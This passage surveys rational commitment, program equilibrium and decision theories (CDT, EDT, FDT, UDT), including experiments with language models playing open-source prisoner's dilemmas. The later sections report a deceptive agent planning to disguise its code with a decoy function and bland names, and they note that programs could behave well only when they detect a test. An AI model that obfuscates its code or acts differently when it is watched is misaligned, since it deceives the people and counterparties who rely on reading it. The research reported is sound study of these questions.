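The philosopher Edward McClennen reached conclusions close to Gauthier's by asking how people should carry out plans. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he distinguished three kinds of chooser, which Strotz's saver can illustrate. On Monday she prefers $120 on Sunday to $100 on Saturday, but on Saturday she will prefer the $100. If she is myopic, she plans to wait and then takes the $100. If she is sophisticated, she predicts this and pays for a lock. If she is resolute, she waits on Saturday because that was her plan, and gets the $120 without paying for a lock.

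McClennen defended resolute choice by arguing that resolute people do better by their own standards. McClennen's *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) makes a similar point about social rules. On the standard theory of rational choice, people can treat a rule only as a maxim, and they have to settle for a second-best outcome when real commitment to the rule would have produced a better one.

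A resolute traveller who decides in the desert to pay will pay in town, and a resolute woman who decides at midnight to drink the toxin will drink it. If resoluteness means following whatever plan looked best at the start, it goes further than Gauthier's test. The unlucky promiser would return the help and accept 0, so his neighbour would be willing to help him in the first place. But a resolute leader would also carry out an apocalyptic threat. (Decision theorists later developed a similar idea under the name "updateless".)

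Critics of resolute choice deny that an earlier ranking of the options can settle what a person should do now. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) compare the strongly resolute person to a machine locked into its plan. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman thought that resolute choice leaves people too little room to respond to a new evaluation of their options. But he also thought that sophisticated choice lets people abandon plans too easily, because they should sometimes stick to a plan despite their current preferences.

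In his 1999 essay *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman instead proposed a test based on how the person will feel when the plan is over. She should stick to the plan against her present preference if she would be glad afterwards that she had, and would regret it if she hadn't. The saver passes this test because on Sunday she will be glad to have the $120, and if she took the $100 on Saturday she will wish she had waited. The woman with the toxin fails it, since she will later regret drinking if she drinks and will have nothing to regret if she doesn't. She therefore shouldn't drink, and if she knows this at midnight she can't rationally intend to.

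The hitchhiker also seems to fail Bratman's condition. If she cares only about her money and her life, she will regret paying the $1,000, because she was already safe when she paid. The condition thus explains how people can resist temptation without external constraints, but not how they can gain the trust of a driver who foresees what they will do.

Gauthier would reject the comparison behind this regret. The traveller may wish she had skipped the last step, but she is glad she followed the whole plan, since without it she would be in the desert. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (2017), Hinchman sides with Bratman and finds the appeal to later regret a compelling solution to the toxin puzzle. Hinchman's earlier *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) raised a counterexample to Bratman's condition and revised the condition to depend on whether a person can trust herself.

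### Changing what one wants

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, written in 2012, MacIntosh argued that Gauthier's farmer would break his promise after all. Gauthier judged ways of deliberating by how well they serve the farmer's aims. Once the neighbour has helped, looking only at future consequences serves those aims best, so the farmer should switch to deliberating that way and keep his labour for himself. The neighbour can foresee this and won't help. Gauthier answered in correspondence that someone who would switch back never had the useful way of deliberating. MacIntosh agreed but thought Gauthier hadn't described a way of deliberating that would last, because the farmer's aims stay the same and keep giving him a reason to switch.

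MacIntosh also thought Gauthier was wrong to give up threats. Kavka's small country can expect to lose much less if it sincerely intends to resist. By refusing to let it form that intention, Gauthier seems to prefer avoiding the worst outcome to getting the best result on average. MacIntosh saw the appeal of this caution, and he didn't think it obvious which of Gauthier's two theories was better on this point. He rejected the later one because he thought it contradicts itself.

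He proposed that rational people should change their desires. When the traveller sees that she will get a lift only if she would pay, she should come to care more about keeping this promise than about the $1,000. In town she pays because she wants to, and she has no reason to change her desires back, since that would frustrate her new desire. Similarly, the woman with the toxin should come to want to drink it, and the leader of the small country should come to want to resist.

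Kavka's leader needed a re-education programme to change his desires, and Kavka barred the woman from using a hypnotist. MacIntosh thought that fully rational people would need neither, because their desires would change as soon as they saw that the change was useful, much as beliefs change in response to evidence. He compared this to growing up. Small children want things for themselves, but they depend on adults, who can tell what they really care about and reward them only when they care about fairness. Acquiring unselfish aims therefore helps children get what they want for themselves.

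The obvious objection is that a desire can be useful to have even if its object isn't worth wanting. MacIntosh replied that any theory with fixed aims contradicts itself. If a treatment would give the leader a useful desire to resist, the theory recommends the treatment because it serves his aims, but also forbids it because it would produce an irrational intention. Parfit would deny that the theory forbids the treatment. The man with the robber in his house had good reason to take a drug that made him act irrationally, and we can recommend the drug without contradiction while condemning what he did under its influence. MacIntosh's argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts that example. He also conceded that some people's desires don't respond to usefulness in this way (Kavka's woman would be one such person), and he counted this as a failure of rationality.

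### Judging the plan or the step

More recently, Andreou argues in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that to gain from cooperation or self-control, people sometimes need to commit to an option they will not prefer when the time comes. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement may find, on every payday, that she would rather spend a little now and leave the saving to her later selves. If she always acts on that preference, she never saves. Andreou is responding to the suspicion that commitment is always either pointless, because the person will prefer the option anyway, or irrational, because she won't and keeping the commitment then seems irrational.

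Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences, and examines several arguments that a rational person can be resolute. One is that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. Another, like Gauthier's, starts from the benefits of deliberating in a certain way. If such arguments succeed, penalties and locks are needlessly roundabout, and only people who are irrationally irresolute need them. The traveller could keep her watch and resolve to pay, although the driver would still have to be able to tell that she was resolute. By the same reasoning, a resolute woman could win the million by resolving to drink the toxin, and she would then drink it.

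Andreou also suggests that part of the dispute comes from judging acts and ways of deliberating by different standards. What a person is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment. When the traveller hands over the money, she is also completing a plan to get home alive for $1,000. Andreou argues that the verdicts on her act and her way of deliberating will agree if both are judged as wholes or both are judged moment by moment. Paying and being disposed to pay both look good when judged as wholes, provided the traveller couldn't have planned to take the lift and then cheat, but both look like a waste of $1,000 when judged from the cash machine onwards.

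Parfit approved of the traveller's disposition because of its effect on her whole life, but condemned the payment because of its effect from then on. A defender of his view can argue that she once had a chance to shape her character, but at the cash machine she can only decide whether to pay.

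## Programs that read each other, from 1984

At the cash machine, the traveller can still reconsider whether to pay. Suppose that before leaving the desert she had handed that decision to a computer program that the driver could read and nobody could later change. He could check whether the program pays on arrival instead of judging her by her face or her past. Such a program is partly one of Schelling's devices, because it takes the later decision away from her, and partly a text for a predictor to read. Whether it would be rational to pay in town no longer matters, because her only decision is which program to submit.

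Choosing a program is easy when only the driver is deciding whether to trust someone, because that person can submit a program that pays. It is harder when two people submit programs at the same time and each wants to commit only if the other does.

### Cooperating with a copy

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. If one player binds herself to cooperate, the other still gains by defecting. As Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, no unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. Each player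 must commit to cooperating only if the other does the same.

A program can express such a condition if it can compare the other program's text with its own. The economist R. Preston McAfee discussed such programs in 1984, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), and J. V. Howard's 1988 article *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* considered programs that recognize copies of themselves. A program can't contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to contain another quotation, and so on forever. Programmers avoid this with a "quine", which stores part of its text once and uses it twice, first as instructions and then as the material to print. Most later models instead give each program both texts.

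Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the general concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that reads the other program and then acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

His best-known example is the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, else defect". If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one of them submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other program defects and she gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, because the other program reads the switch and responds to it. (Halpern and Pass's translucent players only believe that a change of plan might show.)

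This equilibrium is fragile because it depends on the program's exact text. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the program would defect against a copy of itself with an irrelevant comment added. Two people who independently wrote programs for the same rule would almost certainly word them differently, and both would end up with 0. To avoid this, they would have to agree on every character in advance.

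### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A more robust program would look at what the other program does instead of how it is written. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed one in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. If the rules of proof lead only to true conclusions, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

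The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb considered formal systems that can express arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. He showed that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove the first statement only for those P that it can prove anyway, even if everything it proves is true.

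Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The first FairBot can then prove that the second will cooperate, so it cooperates. The second does the same, so P is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on the text of the two programs, so the formal system can go through it too. The system therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
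3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

The two texts don't have to match, so extra comments and commas make no difference. The argument fails at the first step if one program always defects, because that program would defect whatever anyone proved about it.

The same reasoning can also produce mutual defection. If P is the statement that two programs both defect, the same four steps prove P when each program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, even though such a program sounds more trusting than FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when this program meets one that, like FairBot, defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell had listed this as an open problem in 2022. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program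 into the other, and the rules of proof treat the two words alike, so the programs must act in opposite ways. The program that defects without proof of cooperation never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 3, while the more trusting program cooperates and loses 1.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that give up after checking every proof up to some length. Such a program can cooperate with its copy only if it finds a proof, within the limit, that a search with the same limit will succeed. A statement about a search through proofs of up to a million characters takes far fewer than a million characters to write, and if the limit is high enough, the proof fits within it and both programs cooperate.

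Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a mathematical argument. They didn't run the programs, because the searches would take far too long to finish. Their analysis doesn't settle the case where one program cooperates only because its own search has failed. The other program then has to prove that a search with the same limit as its own finds nothing, and nobody knows whether that proof would fit within the limit.

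### Simulating the other program

A program could also simulate the other program and copy what it does, instead of proving things about it. If both do this, however, each simulation starts another and neither program ever acts. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) solved this by adding randomness. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

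Every program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain is certain to end. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average and exceeds 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so two such programs always cooperate.

Now suppose that one of them faces a program that cooperates with probability c. It cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so the other player can expect

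3[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

With ε at 5%, this is 0.15 + 1.85c. A player whose program always defects expects 0.15, and one whose program always cooperates gets 2. Cooperating is best whenever ε is below two-thirds. The keeper/breaker formula gives the same threshold, because the program always trusts keepers and trusts breakers at rate ε, and keeping one's word means giving up a third of what being trusted is worth. Because of this leniency, someone who submits Oesterheld's program loses only 0.05 on average against a defector.

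The method works less well in larger groups. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that with three players, each program simulates two others. It starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, or 1.9 if ε is 5%, so the number of simulations tends to grow without limit. If all the programs read the same random numbers, they can stop at the same depth, which guarantees that the simulations end.

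### What conditional commitments permit

Readable programs can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem", game theorists' name for a result showing that many outcomes can be equilibria. In a two-player game, programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the highest payoff she can secure when the other player tries to keep it as low as possible. Each program plays its part in the outcome if the other program has the expected text, and otherwise punishes the other player.

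In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can always secure 0 by defecting. Suppose two programs each check the other's text and defect if it differs from the one specified. If both checks pass, the first program always cooperates and the second cooperates only 40% of the time. The first player then averages 0.2 and the second 2.6. The first player gets a bad deal, but any other program would get her at most 0, so she has no reason to switch. Two programs that always defect also remain an equilibrium.

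Programs make threats as credible as promises. In the entry game, the incumbent can submit a program that fights any entrant. An entrant that reads it will stay out, and Selten's test doesn't expose the threat as empty, because the incumbent decides nothing after entry. But the entrant could equally submit a program that enters regardless, to which the incumbent's best response is a program that accommodates. The theorem allows both outcomes and doesn't say which to expect. (Later work on "safe Pareto improvements" tries to make the worst outcomes of bargaining less harmful without settling who gets their way.)

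Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar result in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) for commitments that depend on other people's commitments, where players can also choose not to commit. Zhu and colleagues observe that such schemes require people to reveal their strategies or code. In their alternative, each player proposes an action, everyone sees the proposals, and the proposals bind only if everyone accepts them. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but an outside mechanism must enforce the agreement.

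Evolution might favour the better equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds that earned more became more common. Every population ended up fully cooperative, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. These figures depend on which programs the researchers included, and two strangers who meet once can't adjust over many rounds as a population can.

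### Paying to simulate

Simulation takes time and computing power. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other before acting. They found that this option creates equilibria that are better for both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is that the first player can't trust the second. In some other games, it leaves both worse off.

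The hitchhiker illustrates the good case. Suppose that the driver can pay $5 to learn what the traveller's program will do in town. The detour still costs him $100, the fare is $1,000, and the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her. He won't spend the $5 if he is certain she will pay, and she could then get away with a program that doesn't. Morgan and Vardy's objection to costly observation rests on the same reasoning. But there is also an equilibrium in which she submits a program that breaks her promise 5% of the time, and he simulates it 0.1% of the time and otherwise simply takes her. He expects $850 whether or not he checks, and she expects $999,000 whether she keeps or breaks her word. Without the option to simulate, he would drive on and both would get nothing. (That outcome remains an equilibrium too.)

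In the bad case, a merchant can send a caravan to market by either of two roads through a lord's territory. The lord can post guards on one road to seize some of the goods.

| What happens | Merchant gets | Lord gets |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| The caravan avoids the guards | 4 | 1 |
| The caravan meets the guards | −2 | 3 |

If the lord can't predict the merchant, both choose a road at random, and the merchant averages 1 and the lord 2. Now suppose the lord can pay 0.5 to run the program that decides whether the caravan will travel and by which road. If the merchant always sent a caravan, the lord would always pay, and the merchant would always lose 2. In equilibrium, the merchant sends a caravan only half the time and the lord runs the program a third of the time. The merchant then averages 0 and the lord 1, so both are worse off than when the lord couldn't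 run the program. Lowering the price makes the outcome worse. At 0.1, the merchant sends a caravan only 10% of the time and the lord averages 0.2. The traveller gains from being readable because she wants the driver to know what she will do, but the merchant profits only if the lord doesn't know the caravan's plans.

### Is this the program that will act?

All these results assume that each player runs the program they show. But a player could show one program and run another, or edit the program after the other player has read it. Suppose each player can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, if nobody randomizes over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game. Both players therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because a program can't reward or punish differences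 it can't detect.

They also tested partial information by giving each of their eight programs a signal about which program it was facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence and the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when the signal identified the opponent exactly.

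Secure hardware can provide some of the missing assurance. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes "trusted execution environments", sealed areas of a processor that protect code and data even from the computer's owner. Through "remote attestation", the processor issues a signed certificate that identifies the code it is running, so the other party can check that it is the program they read. On recent Nvidia chips, the protection slows computation by at most about 7%.

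The hardware has weaknesses, however. Researchers have extracted secrets from these environments by measuring the timing of memory operations and by exploiting instructions that a processor runs ahead of time. An attacker who obtained the signing key could forge certificates for code that wasn't running. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the program's output. If the owner can ignore the program's decision to pay, the owner isn't committed, so the program must also control the money.

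Another difficulty with simulation is that a program might behave well only when it detects a test. Duclaux and colleagues note that if an opponent sees only how a player's program responds to certain test inputs, the player can change the program's responses to all other inputs without being caught. Oesterheld's program likewise relies on its opponent behaving the same in simulation as in the real game.

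Neural networks are harder still to read. A certificate could confirm which network an AI system uses, but as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, the network may consist of millions or billions of numbers from which a reader can learn little about its behaviour. Checking that two networks are identical is much easier than proving what either will do. But identical networks can act differently if their owners give them different instructions, so the instructions would need checking too.

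### Language models that write and read code

One way around this problem is to have a language model write an ordinary program that plays on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether language models understand such programs. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Mistral Small was right 40% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned step by step.

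These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But the test covered only how strategies treat an unconditional cooperator, which is easier to work out than what two programs will do when each one's choice depends on the other's. We also can't tell from the overall accuracy how often a model would trust a partner that would break its word.

In a second experiment, pairs of Kimi K2 agents wrote programs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches the agents saw each other's code and the results and rewrote their programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximize their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times. The deceptive agents didn't score much better than their opponents.

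Programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, but mostly by rewriting their programs between matches, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. Because the agents met repeatedly, they could cooperate through ordinary reciprocity. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether language models would reach a program equilibrium in a single encounter.

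It does show that an agent can try to make readable code misleading. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a much simpler rule. The program it wrote had no decoy, but the prediction steps had bland names, as planned. Anyone who traced the code could still have worked out what it did.

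Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The two programs in each game were written without coordination. Over ten runs of a 20-round game, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This cooperation is much less fragile than cooperation based on Tennenholtz's test for identical text. But the instructions suggested strategies such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) as a fallback, so the programs may have kept cooperating because of those strategies rather than because they compared code.

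Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write a program in response to its opponent's code, then improve it using error messages and the results of trial games. In three simple coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best joint outcome. In a harder game, where two players had to collect food together, results varied widely and got worse in the later stages. Neither kind of game tests credibility, because the players shared the rewards and so had nothing to gain by letting each other down.

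### Cooperating on a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested a cruder kind of information. They told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and asked them to play a single prisoner's dilemma. They sampled each decision ten times. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

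Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models that responded to the score often treated it as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and they usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a player expects the other to match her choice with probability b, she gets 2b on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she should cooperate if b is above 50%. In a few cases, the models assumed instead that a player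 who didn't match would make the opposite choice. Defecting then gets her b + 3(1 − b) on average, so b has to be above 75% for her to cooperate. Both calculations treat a player's own choice as evidence about the other's, as evidential decision theory recommends. Functional decision theory gives exact copies a related reason to cooperate. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally instead, treating the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect.

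A similarity score gives weaker protection than readable code. If a player replaces her program with one that defects, she changes what the other program reads. But players learn the similarity score before they choose, so defecting doesn't lower it. The score is useful only if it predicts what the other player will do, and most of the models were poor at judging this. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized that it was meaningless. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

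The researchers then calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers to sets of questions. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions led to cooperation in most games. On a set of very hard expert questions, the models' answers differed so much that they almost always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning on the same expert questions and judged their similarity themselves, they rated themselves as much more alike. Their average payoff rose to 1.62, even though their answers were no more similar.

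## Decision theories for agents that are predicted, from 2004

In the version of Newcomb's problem described in *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, a programmer reads each player's code and fills the boxes according to what the code will choose. People who would take one box themselves and people who would take both agree that someone submitting a program before the prediction should submit one that takes one box. They disagree about what an agent should do if it still has a choice after the prediction.

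Such an agent could bind itself before each prediction, if it knows the prediction is coming and has a way to bind itself. Or it could use a decision theory that recommends the action it would have bound itself to take, even when nothing binds it.

### Binding before the prediction

The philosopher Simon Burgess argued in 2004 that Newcomb's problem has two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has gathered the information for its forecast. During that stage the agent can still influence what goes into the opaque box, so Burgess advised her to commit to taking only that box. After that, he thought, the evidence supports taking both boxes.

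An agent who knows both halves of this advice may have trouble following the first. If her commitment is only a resolution, she can foresee that she will soon have a reason to drop it. The woman in Kavka's toxin puzzle had the same trouble, and Burgess (2012) compared the two puzzles in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*. His advice therefore seems to require a commitment that will last through the second stage.

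This may be easier for a computer program than for a person, because a program may be able to rewrite itself. Suppose a program follows CDT. It can rewrite itself at 10:00, a predictor who is right 99% of the time will scan it at 11:00, and it will choose between the usual boxes at noon. Rewriting itself to take one box would raise its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so CDT recommends the change.

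Now suppose the predictor scanned the program at 9:00. At 10:00, the program can no longer affect what is in the opaque box, and becoming a program that takes one box would only cost it $1,000. It therefore doesn't modify itself, and it takes both boxes at noon. A competent predictor would have foreseen this at 9:00, so the opaque box is probably empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out, as earlier authors had, that under CDT an agent should stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for any already under way. A program that made this change at 10:00 would then take one box if the predictor scanned it after 10:00 and both boxes if the predictor had scanned it before. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory of rational choice would imply that agents should use it. They report that Burgess and the philosopher James Joyce accept CDT's inconsistency as rational.

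Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if agents do badly only because they can't bind themselves, their decision theory is not to blame. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10.

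Taking each piece is a small gain for Eve, whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. CDT and EDT both tell her to take each piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first 20, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argued against the idea behind this defence, which he called the Binding Principle. It holds that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The principle would also help defend CDT against the complaint that people who take both of Newcomb's boxes end up poor, since they could have become rich by binding themselves in time.

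He also pointed out that "binding" can mean either having extra options that lead straight to the results of a plan, such as those Schelling's devices provide, or having the willpower to carry the plan out. Someone who strictly follows CDT or EDT needs the extra options, because if she used willpower to carry out a plan that her theory forbids, she would no longer be following the theory. Meacham described an alternative, "cohesive" decision theory, on which agents do what they would have bound themselves to do.

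### Theories that need no binding

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a similar idea in 2009 under the name updateless decision theory (UDT). In most decision theories, an agent revises her beliefs based on what she observes and then chooses the best act. An updateless agent instead compares policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. She uses the beliefs she started with to work out how well each policy would do, and then follows the best one. Her observations still determine which part of the policy applies.

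An updateless hitchhiker still compares the policies of paying and refusing after she reaches town. If the driver predicts accurately enough, paying is the better policy, so she pays. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, she doesn't need to have made a plan in the desert.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), published in 2010, lets the agent revise her beliefs but changes how she compares her options. She treats her choice as the output of an abstract computation. A predictor with an accurate model of her has, in effect, run the same computation, so when she imagines choosing differently, she also imagines the prediction being different.

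The theory needs a reason to treat predictors differently from other things that correlate with a choice. Yudkowsky found one by comparing Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. EDT tells people not to smoke, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Someone who follows CDT would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the predictor made its forecast, because that would make her rich. But she would turn down a chance to commit to not smoking, even before the cancer spread, because that would do nothing for her health. So the two cases differ even by CDT's standards, because the predictor's forecast depends on how she decides and the lesion doesn't.

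Yudkowsky and Soares later built functional decision theory (FDT) on this distinction. They wrote the three theories in matching forms:

- EDT: choose the act a that maximizes E[V | x, act = a]
- CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E[V | do(act = a), x]
- FDT: choose the act a that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

E[V] is the expected value of the outcome, and x is what the agent has observed. P stands for her beliefs, and G is a diagram showing what depends on what. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on that variable, and leaves the rest unchanged.

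A CDT agent imagines changing only her physical act and its effects, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision procedure for the inputs it has received. Her act and any accurate prediction of it both depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence", the same relation they describe between their two distant calculators.

The position of x matters too. In CDT and EDT, the observation is a fact that every option has to fit. In FDT, it is one of the inputs to the procedure, so the agent can consider that she might have observed something else if her procedure had a different output. (Yudkowsky and Soares actually prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as UDT does, but they expect the difference to matter only when several agents interact.)

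Suppose an FDT agent sees that both of Newcomb's boxes are full. She reasons that if her decision procedure took both boxes on seeing them full, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box with the larger prize empty. She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind. The table gives each kind of agent's average winnings, assuming that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that being left in the desert counts as zero.

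| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Takes one box: $990,000 | Takes one box: $990,000 |
| Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Takes both boxes: $11,000 | Takes one box if both are full: $990,010 |
| The hitchhiker | Refuses to pay: $10,000 | Refuses to pay: $10,000 | Pays: $989,010 |

EDT does well only while the agent doesn't know the outcome, because once she can see the money, or has arrived in town, her choice is no longer evidence about whether she will be rich or rescued. An EDT agent would therefore pay for a blindfold in the transparent version. FDT earns the extra $10 there because, in the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs, the agent finds the larger box empty and takes the $1,000.

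FDT also applies to predictions that people make about themselves. In one example, a woman values being fit at $1,000,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and she would pay $1,000 to skip each one. If she follows CDT, she reasons that today's visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for fitness, so she never goes. If she follows FDT and sees no relevant difference between today's visit and later ones, she assumes that she will decide the same way each time, so she goes. Strotz's saver could do without her lock for the same reason. But the argument depends on the visits being alike in relevant ways, and someone who wants to skip the gym can usually find a reason to treat today as an exception.

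Defenders of CDT usually answer tables like the one above by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people. One can always invent a predictor who rewards a silly rule, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Parfit's demon, who rewarded beliefs about people called Bertie, served a similar purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds to what people will do, whatever their reasons for doing it. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than its rivals.

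Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't precisely define what makes a decision problem fair. In their example, someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent can never avoid it, while other agents can.

### A coin that has already landed

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, posed "counterfactual mugging", a case for which UDT and TDT recommend different choices. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over $100 if asked on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains the arrangement and asks for the $100.

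Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, or $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. Anyone who knew about the game in advance would want to commit herself to paying. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. So does TDT, because the agent accepts that the coin landed tails before she asks what depends on her choice, and by then she can no longer win the $10,000. UDT recommends paying. FDT does too, as long as the beliefs in P still give heads and tails equal probability.

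The same feature of TDT causes trouble in the hitchhiker case. Yudkowsky believed that an agent following TDT would pay the driver. But if the driver sometimes predicts wrongly, a traveller who first accepts that she is in town can argue that her choice no longer affects whether she gets there.

Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor isn't very accurate. Suppose that on heads the predictor has probability t of rewarding a person who would have paid, and probability f of rewarding one who would have refused. Paying is then worth 5,000t − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000f, so paying is better whenever t exceeds f by more than 0.01. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of people, paying is better when its accuracy is above 50.5%.

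Paying is harder to defend here than in the hitchhiker case. The traveller who pays has been rescued, so she can say the whole bargain was good for her. The person who hands over $100 gets nothing, and her policy would have benefited her only in a situation that didn't arise. She is more like someone whose threat has failed. Gauthier's test compares keeping a commitment with never having had it, so by that test she should refuse.

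An updateless agent also has to decide how much of its knowledge to set aside. Suppose the predictor uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin, with an even digit counting as heads and an odd one as tails. An agent that didn't know the digit would have wanted to commit to paying, but one that had always known it was odd would not. To apply the theory, we have to say which earlier state of knowledge the agent should decide from, and it is hard to see why any one state would be the right choice.

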